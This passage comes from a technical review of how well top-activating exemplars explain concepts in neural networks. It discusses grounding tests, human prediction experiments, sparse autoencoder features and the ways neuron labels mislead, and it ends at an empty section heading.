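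However, this only works for candidates that someone has thought of. Räz relates this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument from a bad lot, which says that the best hypothesis on a list may be false, because the true one may not be on the list. A network can also represent things for which people have no concept, so there may be no true hypothesis to list. In *From Activation to Intervention*, images with low activation made a language model's predictions for bird features more accurate, but the model still chose the wrong image more than a quarter of the time.

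Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses. For example, a synthetic exemplar depends on how well the optimisation worked, while TCAV does not, because it starts from a researcher's own examples. If both indicate stripes, the evidence is stronger than from either alone. The two are less independent than they seem, though, if the same person picks the examples for TCAV and interprets the synthetic exemplar, because a feature that this person overlooks will be missing from both. Räz also proposes testing the methods on synthetic data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. Researchers could then measure how often a method finds the right concept in that data, but someone would first have to decide which intermediate concepts to label.

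So salience is enough to set aside "grue", but not to choose between zebras and stripes. That choice requires images that show one without the other, and someone has to find or make them.

### Other senses of grounding

Researchers also speak of grounding when they mean something other than showing people examples. The main senses lead to different tests:

| Sense of grounding | What has to be true of the concept |
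|---|---|
| By examples | People can understand it from its exemplars |
| In the right place | Its activation comes from the part of the image where a person would look |
| In the defining attribute | Its activation changes when that attribute changes and everything else stays the same |
| In a human label | Its activation matches what people have labelled with some word |

A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another.

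### The right place

Concept bottleneck models need labelled images to learn their named concepts, such as "curved beak". The standard source is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single annotator recorded which attributes it showed. But researchers usually train on a processed version with 112 concepts. It gives every photograph of a species the same labels, using for each concept the value most common among that species' photographs, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head still has labels for its tail.

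Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested which part of the bird such concepts respond to. They built a model in which each concept's activation comes from a single image patch, 33 pixels wide, so that they could trace the activation exactly to that patch. They measured how often the patch was within a set distance of the body part that the concept describes. That distance was 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

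When the model was trained on labels for whole species, concepts about the head peaked near the head 80% of the time, but concepts about the body peaked near the body only 18% of the time. Concepts for the body, wings and tail mostly drew on the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and under this labelling the species determines every concept, so a patch of the head is enough to predict the colour of the tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

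Blurring parts of the photographs gave a similar result for the model trained on species labels. Activations in this model range from −1 to 1. Blurring the head lowered the activation of concepts about the head by 0.755 on average, while blurring any other part lowered the activation of concepts about that part by only 0.135.

This is a clear case in which people could see a shared feature that doesn't drive the activation. The top images for a concept like "striped wing" would mostly show species with striped wings, so viewers would agree on the name, even though the activation often came from the heads. People chose these concepts in advance, but the same thing could happen to a concept that nobody labelled, wherever one visible feature reliably predicts another.

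The percentages apply to a model that the researchers built for this test. Standard bottleneck models combine information from the whole image, so they don't provide a comparable map of where each activation comes from. Blurring works for any model, and Saralajew and colleagues tried it on a concept embedding model, a widely used variant. Blurring the relevant body part lowered its concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone inspecting the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why.

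### The defining attribute

Even if the activation comes from the right part of the image, it may depend on the wrong property of that part, such as a wing's colour when people assume it is the pattern. The direct test is to compare activations on a minimal pair, which is two images that differ in only one attribute.

Lovering and Pavlick could make such pairs easily because a program generated their drawings. They sampled 1,000 arrangements of positions and sizes and drew each one in all 18 combinations of layout, shape and outline, so two drawings could differ only in whether they had ovals or rectangles. The networks were about 98% accurate on these drawings, so their answers did depend on the attributes that defined the classes.

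The researchers then made the task harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, so a network could do very well in training by learning colours and ignoring shapes. On minimal pairs in which colour no longer matched the class, networks already trained on large image collections were still right 75% of the time, and networks trained from scratch did worse. An exemplar set drawn from the training images could not have shown whether a network relied on colour or shape, because nearly all the images of a "dax" had the same colour.

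Minimal pairs test the network's answers but don't establish that any particular direction inside it is responsible for them. In another experiment, Lovering and Pavlick trained simple detectors to identify the layout from a network's activations, then removed the direction that best separated one layout from another. The detectors' accuracy fell to around chance, but the classifier that named the drawings still got the layout right far more often than chance. It apparently relied on information about layout that the detectors had not used. Lovering and Pavlick could not say whether this reflects how the networks represent the drawings or a flaw in the removal method, which deletes only linearly encoded information.

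This work dates from 2022, and its drawings are far simpler than photographs, where one can rarely change an attribute without changing something else. For photographs, the later VisCoIN and *From Activation to Intervention* work in the opposite direction. Their edits start from a concept's activation and show which attribute changes, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. But such an edit can alter more than one thing, as the squint and the beard showed.

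### A matching label

The oldest of these tests compares a unit with a dictionary of labelled concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to measure interpretability without having people inspect every unit. They merged several image collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other things, mostly pixel by pixel. This gave them over a thousand concepts.

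For each unit k, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. The region of image x where the unit is above its threshold is M_k(x), and the region that people labelled with concept c is L_c(x). The score is the overlap between the two regions divided by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

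A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this score is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, it gets the one with the highest score. The threshold is low. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, people have labelled 400 pixels as "lamp", and 20 pixels belong to both. The score is 20/480, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 80% of its active pixels lie outside lamps and it misses 95% of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked, which was the comparison they wanted to make.

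They also checked the labels with people, who saw 15 highly activating image regions for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dictionary had few words for simple patterns. These percentages cover only units for which people had already accepted a human description.

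A unit's match with a label is at least not automatic. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them but preserved the layer's information. The number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%.

But a word can fit the evidence and still be wrong. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described the same unit as "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit because crosswalks consist of parallel lines, and we could tell which is right only by testing the unit on a picture that has one and not the other. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this problem, which is the same as the one with zebras and stripes.

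Network Dissection is now mainly of historical interest for the large dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders produce. A later version replaced the hand-marked regions with automatic segmentation, and descriptions written by language models have since removed the limit on vocabulary. But these descriptions again rely on the exemplars as evidence, with a language model interpreting them instead of a viewer.

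High agreement with labels can even be a sign that something is wrong. Saralajew and colleagues found that the attribute labels CUB assigns to each species match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that responded only to what a photograph shows would match the species labels about that often. The standard models they tested reached about 95%, which is possible only by recognising the species and predicting attributes that may not be visible.

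A concept can also have the wrong meaning when people have named it but not labelled it in the training images. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If training only rewards correct decisions to stop or go, the concept named "red light" may come to respond to pedestrians as well. Every decision is still correct, because the car has to stop in both cases. The error becomes dangerous when a new rule allows the car to drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, because the car may have registered a pedestrian only as a red light.

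The top images could expose this mistake, since a pedestrian on an empty road would stand out among the images for "red light". But if the concept responds most strongly to a pedestrian and a red light together, its top images will all show people crossing at red lights, and the name will seem to fit.

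## Whether people can predict a concept's response from its images

If people have learned something from a concept's exemplars, they should be able to predict how the concept will respond to images they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this since about 2020, at first on single units of older networks and more recently on features from sparse autoencoders.

### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test in which a person has to pick one of two images. Each trial concerns one concept:

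1. On one side of the screen, the person sees nine exemplars. On the other side are nine images that activate the concept least.
2. In the middle are two new photographs, the query images. One activates the concept strongly, and the other is among those that activate it least.
3. The person picks the photograph that they expect to activate the concept strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
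4. The screen then shows which answer was right.

Participants don't need to know anything about neural networks. The researchers told lay participants that the exemplars were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be a favorite too.

The concepts were channels of InceptionV1, with each channel's activation averaged over all positions in the image. The natural exemplars and the query images came from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the synthetic exemplars were made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels with natural exemplars, with synthetic ones, and with only the query images. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and 82% with synthetic ones. Without exemplars, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they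 chose correctly, they were also more confident with natural exemplars than with synthetic ones, and almost four seconds faster on average.

Because guessing alone gives 50%, the raw percentages make the exemplars look more informative than they are. A common correction is

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c},$$

where p is the share of correct answers and c is the share that people would get without the exemplars. If people know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, k is the share of trials in which they know it. With c = 0.5, natural exemplars score 0.84 and synthetic ones 0.64, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 20. Real people are often somewhere between knowing and guessing, but the correction makes it easier to compare tests with different chance levels.

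### Why photographs did better

Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a simple baseline, and were surprised that they did better than the synthetic images. One possible reason is that the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs, far outside the range people had to judge. But when the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the photographs' level of activation, the synthetic images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

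One could object that the comparison was unfair, because the query images were photographs too. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs in practice, but it doesn't show that the synthetic images misrepresent the channels. They might accurately show what activates a channel and still be hard for people to match to a photograph.

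A second experiment, with 23 participants (ten of them experts) and 80 channels, varied how many images people saw. With one exemplar and no low-activating images for contrast, people were right 73% of the time for natural exemplars and about 65% for synthetic ones. With nine exemplars and nine low-activating images, as in the first experiment, they were right 91% of the time for natural exemplars and 72% for synthetic ones. The natural score was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the synthetic score was ten points lower, so the synthetic score seems to depend more on which channels and people are in the experiment.

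Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. This suggests that the task relies on ordinary visual judgment and that later studies could recruit participants online.

The first experiment also addressed the suspicion that published feature visualisations look convincing because researchers pick the best ones. The researchers hand-picked nine of the 45 channels for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was not significant for either kind of exemplar alone. When the researchers combined both kinds, they found a small but significant effect. With only ten participants, the experiment can rule out a large advantage for hand-picked channels but not a modest one.

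Accuracy also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten people chose correctly with synthetic exemplars, while nine did with natural ones. For another, it was the other way round. The easiest channels tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. But the researchers say they were often surprised that people chose correctly, and couldn't explain how they did it.

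The researchers deliberately made the task as easy as possible. The strongly activating query image was always among the top 110 of the 50,000 photographs, and the other was among the bottom 20. The scores are therefore close to an upper limit on what people can predict from such exemplars.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

People can pass this test with the wrong interpretation. Someone who thinks the zebra concept responds to dry grass will still choose a photograph of a zebra over one of a lorry. To find out whether people know what causes the activation, researchers have to change something in an image and ask people how the activation will change.

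In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies, and covered a different part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They positioned one square to make the activation as low as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants saw nine exemplars for the unit and were asked to predict which copy activates it more.

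Synthetic exemplars should have had an advantage here, because a synthetic image is supposed to contain only what raises the activation. Photographs of dogs nearly always show both the eyes and the rest of the face, so they may not reveal which of these a unit responds to.

In each of the experiment's five conditions, 50 people recruited online each completed 18 trials on units of InceptionV1. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic exemplars, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The differences between these four conditions were not significant. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the participants, so misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the low scores.

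In the fifth condition, people saw no exemplars and were still right 60% of the time. They could use what they already knew about photographs and about what in them is likely to affect a program's response. The researchers found two rules that are each right 63% of the time without using any information about the unit. One is to always pick the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other is to always pick the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

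A prediction test therefore needs a condition without exemplars. If we assume that people without exemplars would be guessing, and so would be right 50% of the time, an accuracy of 68% gives a corrected score of 0.36. With the measured baseline of 60%, the score is only 0.20, which means the exemplars helped with about a fifth of the trials that people would otherwise have got wrong. In the earlier test by Borowski and colleagues, people without reference images scored close to 50%, so using the measured baseline instead of 50% made little difference.

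The occlusion test is a crude measure of causal understanding. A square that large can hide several things at once, and, like a heat map, the test shows only where the important part of an image is. People also did better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation, so some of their errors came from pairs with nearly equal effects. Even so, the results are clear evidence that synthetic exemplars of this kind don't give people a better grasp of causes than photographs do.

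### Nine networks and harder images

Both studies tested a single network that was already several years old. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the original forced-choice test on nine networks. They ranged in size from InceptionV1 (which the paper calls GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images and others on about one million.

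There was some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because with more units, more features can each have their own. The researchers tested this on 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants and 76,000 responses that passed quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Units were no easier to predict in networks that were larger, were trained on more images, or classified photographs more accurately, although classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. People scored somewhat lower on the most recent designs than on InceptionV1. These designs included a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information between them.

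Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic ones on every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test synthetic exemplars on vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them for those networks. Synthetic exemplars worked better for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than for the ordinary version, but natural photographs were still far more helpful.

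The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same exemplars but no longer took the query images from the extremes of the unit's activations. In the easiest of these versions, the strongly activating query image came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and was close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell further with query images from the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tried only with natural exemplars.

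ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so about 12,800 of them would still activate a unit more strongly than a query image at the 99th percentile. The query images in the easy version came from roughly the top 200, so people who did well there had learned to recognise a very small part of what activates the unit. The units that were easiest to predict in the easy version didn't reliably stay easy in the harder ones, so a high score at the extremes is weak evidence of how well people would do elsewhere.

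The harder query images may have been a different kind of image from the exemplars, in which case no one could have been expected to match them. The researchers checked for this by looking at the distribution of each unit's activations, and found one peak with a smooth tail instead of a separate cluster at the top. But a polysemantic unit could also have such a distribution if the different kinds of image it responds to activate it at overlapping strengths.

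### What the low-activating images give away

The baseline for the scores of about 80% is also in question because Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could get the right answer by elimination. If the low-activating images all show corn and so does one of the query images, the other one must be right, even if the person has no idea what the unit responds to. Some participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had described doing this.

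To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine networks, keeping the low-activating images but replacing the exemplars with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. People should have scored 50% if they relied only on the exemplars, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

With ordinary exemplars, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since the vision transformer is further above its baseline. But that conclusion depends on the correction method. The formula above, with c = 0.60 for ResNet-50 and c = 0.536 for ViT-B/32, gives both networks a score of about 0.57. So the control experiment removes the evidence for ResNet-50's lead, but it is only weak evidence that the vision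 transformer is easier to understand.

In defence of the original test, knowing what a concept doesn't respond to is part of understanding it. But if people can score 60% without useful exemplars, we can't attribute all of an 83% score to the exemplars, because that score measures what people learn from both sets of images together.

### Better synthetic exemplars

The poor results for synthetic exemplars come from one family of methods, and newer methods may do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called MACO. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Older methods optimise both, and on deep networks they tend to fill the image with fine, noisy detail. MACO fixes the strengths at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the positions,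 which people rely on more to recognise objects.

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion test to compare MACO with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The study had 174 participants and covered three networks, including a vision transformer. People were right significantly more often with the MACO images, while the older images gave no significant improvement over seeing no exemplars. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three to predict.

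This shows that a better method can make synthetic exemplars more useful. However, the experiment didn't include photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are as good as natural exemplars. It also tested only the output units, which each stand for a class such as "white shark". People may find these easier to recognise than the unlabelled concepts inside a network.

### Sparse autoencoder features

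The scores so far are for single units and may not apply to sparse autoencoder features, which researchers now often study instead. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that researchers very often evaluate sparse autoencoders for images without asking people whether they understand the features. Automated substitutes for human judgments include that paper's own score, which uses language models, and the index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023).

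Colin and colleagues did ask people. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on large image collections for use in many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

To choose comparable features, the researchers took the same 559 photographs for every model and found the three features that mattered most in classifying each photograph. This gave them between 500 and 1,300 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw nine of the photographs that activated it most, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made with MACO.

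In one task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They no longer had two images to choose from, so they couldn't find the answer by elimination. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The click score compares the heat map's value at the clicked pixel with its values elsewhere. A pixel with the average value scores 50, and the pixel with the highest value scores 100. If 70% of the pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the image scores 75, because 85% is halfway between 70% and 100%.

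For the descriptions, a version of CLIP measured how well the text matched small crops from the top photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. A separate language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The medians for the first three measures and the average confidence were:

| Model | Click score | Match of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
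| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

On all three measures of understanding, the four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a model of comparable size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest click score and agreement, so someone who feels sure of what a set of exemplars shows may well be wrong.

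Models that did better at practical tasks did not have features that people understood better, which agrees with the 2023 comparison of nine networks. People tended to understand features better in models whose features were active in small areas of the image. But these are correlations across only six models. The researchers also chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour models trained to classify.

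The 86 for ViT-B shouldn't be compared with the 92% for InceptionV1, because click scores are not percentages of correct answers. Random clicks would average 40 in the example above, because most of the image is below the average value, so a score of 50 isn't quite chance level. A person who always clicked on the main object might do well without understanding the feature, as the occlusion test showed for a similar rule. The heat maps are estimates, but the models stayed in broadly the same order when the researchers rescored the clicks with a different method.

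The study shows that people can often locate and describe sparse autoencoder features, but not whether these features are easier to understand than single units, because it didn't test units on the same tasks. Participants saw photographs, heat maps and synthetic images together, so we can't tell which kind of exemplar helped. The best evidence on that question is still the older work on units, where photographs consistently worked at least as well as synthetic images.

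### High scores for concepts that look the same

These experiments all test one concept at a time. A high score in the forced-choice test shows that people can use a concept's images to tell a photograph that activates the concept very strongly from one that activates it very little. They can do this without knowing how the concept differs from others in the same model.

Suppose that features 12 and 840 of a sparse autoencoder both have zebras as their top images. In a trial for either feature, people see a zebra and a lorry as the query images and choose the zebra. Both features score 100%, even if nobody could say which set of exemplars belongs to which feature. A test of whether people can tell the two features apart would need a query image that activates feature 12 but not feature 840. Choosing query images from the extremes of one feature at a time doesn't ensure that such an image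 appears.

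## What the strongest activations leave out

If a concept is active on 2,500 images in a pool of 50,000, its nine exemplars are 0.36% of the images that activate it. Nine of those images drawn at random could still give a fair impression of the concept, but the exemplars are the nine that activate it most. Anyone who defines the concept by its exemplars assumes that the other 2,491 images show the same thing, only less clearly.

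This assumption can be false in several ways. Weaker activations may come from different content, and the top images in another pool may be of a different kind. The feature that the top images share may also have little to do with the activation.

### What causes the weaker activations

Some researchers have called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 most activating images show the same kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit of AlexNet that meets this standard, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. They recorded its activation on about 720,000 photographs, including 1,241 of Monarchs, so the top 60 contained less than 5% of the Monarchs. The other Monarch photographs produced activations ranging from high to low, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

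About 120,000 photographs activated the unit to some degree, and only about 1% of them showed Monarchs. Monarchs appear in only 0.17% of the collection, so even a good detector could have more false alarms than hits. They were still more than five times as common among the photographs that activated the unit as in the whole collection. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that Monarchs have more often than other classes do.

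They found no unit that came close to separating a class from all the others. In the best case, 8% of the Monarch photographs activated a unit more strongly than any photograph of something else. They also looked at the three units that network dissection, Bau and colleagues' labelling method, had rated as the best bus detectors in three other networks. None met the 75% standard, so a unit can be a detector by one common measure and not by another.

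Generated images often suggested a different concept for a unit than its most activating photographs did. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 generated images per unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. In the layer that contains the butterfly unit, at least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 3.1% of the units. Even for those units, the object viewers named matched the class of the most activating photograph in only 23% of cases.

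In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from labelled objects instead of units. For each object, they picked the AlexNet channel whose most active regions best overlapped the regions people had labelled. They then showed one picture from each tenth of the overlap scores, instead of only the best matches. For dogs and airplanes, the channel's active regions made sense only in the upper tenths. Many other pictures of the same objects had no overlap at all, often because no part of the picture activated the channel above the threshold used in network dissection.

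These pictures are sorted by overlap, not activation, so they don't directly show what causes the weaker activations. But they show that a channel can locate the dog very well in some pictures and miss it in many others. A weighted combination of all the channels in the layer gave sensible regions for most of the displayed pictures, including those with little overlap. This suggests that the network spreads its information about dogs over many channels. If so, no single channel's exemplars can show everything the network treats as a dog.

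Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that when images were ranked by how strongly they activated the channel best at locating trains, the first picture of a train came only 27th. Someone who saw only the nine strongest images would not have linked the channel to trains.

A unit can also respond to one thing strongly and to another weakly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided the range from zero to a unit's highest activation into eight equal steps and looked at which classes of image fell into each. In ResNet-50, the strongest activations of neuron 136 come from snow and skiing, and its weaker ones from dogs and similar animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds at most levels, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Exemplars would give roughly the right idea of neuron 140, but would not show that neuron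 136 responds to dogs.

### Another pool, another concept

The clearest evidence that a concept's apparent meaning can depend on the pool comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most, as one would with images.

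They did this separately in four collections, with about 625,000 sentences in all. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each set suggests a clear concept, but the three concepts are unrelated.

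To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Two people judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

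Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences for a direction are often neighbours, so they look related even if the direction has no meaning of its own.
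- Some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one collection didn't hold in all the others.

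Bolukbasi and colleagues left images for future work, and their numbers don't measure how often the illusion occurs in image models. But the first two reasons could apply to images. Photographs of birds and photographs of street scenes differ at least as much as questions and novels do, and image models also tend to place similar pictures close together. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several collections, which is equally sensible for images and takes little extra work.

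### Checking a label on new images

Even with a suitable pool, the top images may share a feature that merely accompanies what the concept responds to. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such features. The method takes a neuron's 20 most activating images, crops each to its most active region, and groups similar crops. It then uses a model like CLIP to find the phrases on a fixed list that best match each group. For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a small classifier, the high-activation images yielded two possible labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat".

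To test a label, the researchers first find the activation that only 1% of the images in the pool exceed. They then give the label to a text-to-image generator, which draws a set of new pictures D, and calculate the share of these pictures that exceed the threshold T:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\{h_i(x) > T\}.$$

This share, the activation rate, was 0.98 for the curly coat but only 0.26 for the beards. The coat is therefore a much better label, although both labels came from the neuron's top images.

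The result is less conclusive about the beards than it seems. A rate of 0.26 is 26 times the rate in the pool, so either the beards or something the generator draws with them raises the activation. The generator may have drawn different beards from those in the exemplars, for example on men instead of dogs. The high rate for the coat has a similar weakness, because a generator can hardly draw a curly coat without an animal. The new images contain the feature, but they don't hold everything else constant as a minimal pair does.

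The rate at which pictures matching a label activate a neuron also can't show that the label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it, and "poodle" will have a rate close to 1. Finding the mistake requires testing pictures that the label doesn't cover.

On ResNet-50, the labels from the full method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best alternative. But Ji and colleagues discard every label that scores below the initial average and then recalculate the average, so the score is high partly because they select labels with the same measure they use to evaluate them. Without this step, the average was 73%.

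### False alarms

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often a neuron is active on images that don't show what its label describes. They studied a layer of 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. The label for neuron 43 was "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a main road. The neuron was active on 95.5% of the pictures that an image search returned for this term, but also on 85% of the pictures without a central reservation.

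The false alarms became less common at higher activations. Of the pictures without a central reservation, 58% activated the neuron at more than 20% of its maximum, 19.7% at more than 40%, and 2.9% at more than 60%.

Dalal and colleagues interpret such a percentage as the share of detections that would be wrong, but that share also depends on how common the object is. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 pictures show a central reservation. With a threshold of 60%, the neuron would respond to about 288 of the other 9,900 pictures. Even if all 100 correct pictures also passed the threshold, 74% of the detections would be wrong. With a threshold of zero, about 99% would be wrong.

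The rates also depend on the pool. The researchers repeated the measurement on photographs from ADE20K, the collection used to train the network. Neuron 43 was active on 45% of the pictures without a central reservation, down from 85%. For the label "cross walk", false alarms at more than 40% of the maximum rose from 1.5% on the search results to 9.8% on ADE20K. This is some evidence from images that a label can fit one pool better than another, although it shows a difference in error rates and not, as in BERT, an entirely different concept.

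Several neurons together can be more reliable than one. Neuron 22, one of four labelled "skyscraper", was active on 55% of the pictures without skyscrapers. All four neurons were active on only 13% of the pictures without skyscrapers, but on 81% of the pictures with them. Fong and Vedaldi also found that a combination of channels usually represents an object better than any single channel.

### Whether the strongest activations matter most

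One defense of exemplar sets is that they don't need to represent the whole range of activations. A strong activation affects later layers more than a weak one, so the strongest activations may be the ones that matter for the output. They may also be the purest cases of the concept, with the weaker ones mostly noise.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the claim about the output. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) on each of 50,000 photographs. Write I(x) for the combined change on image x, and order the N images from the highest activation of the channel to the lowest. The share of the channel's total effect that comes from the top fraction β is

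$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, this would be the same as β. The averages were:

| Images with the highest activation | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
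| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The defence is right about single images, since an image among the top 15 has almost nine times the effect of an average image. But there are so few of these images that together they account for only about a quarter of one per cent of the channel's effect. Explaining most of the effect would mean looking at thousands of images.

The measure may exaggerate how evenly the effect is spread. It adds up absolute changes, so many tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones, even if the tiny ones never alter a decision. Removing a channel by setting it to zero may also give it an unusual value if it is nearly always active. The figures don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoder features, which are already zero on most images, so removing them from those images changes nothing. Their effect must come from the images that activate them, but there could still be 2,500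 of those, and people see only nine.

The claim that strong activations are the purest cases has better support. Neuron 43's false alarms fell from 85% to 2.9% as the threshold rose, and nearly all the top images of the butterfly unit showed Monarchs. Ji and colleagues also argue that low activations can lead to ambiguous labels, and they interpret only neurons whose high activations stand out clearly from the median.

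But the purest images can't reveal a second concept that activates the unit less strongly. The top images of neuron 136 are a good guide to its response to snow, but they don't show that it also responds to dogs. The channel for trains contradicts the claim itself, since none of its 26 strongest images showed trains. Exemplars are therefore a reasonable way to find out what a concept responds to most, but they may not show everything it responds to.

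### Sampling across the activation range

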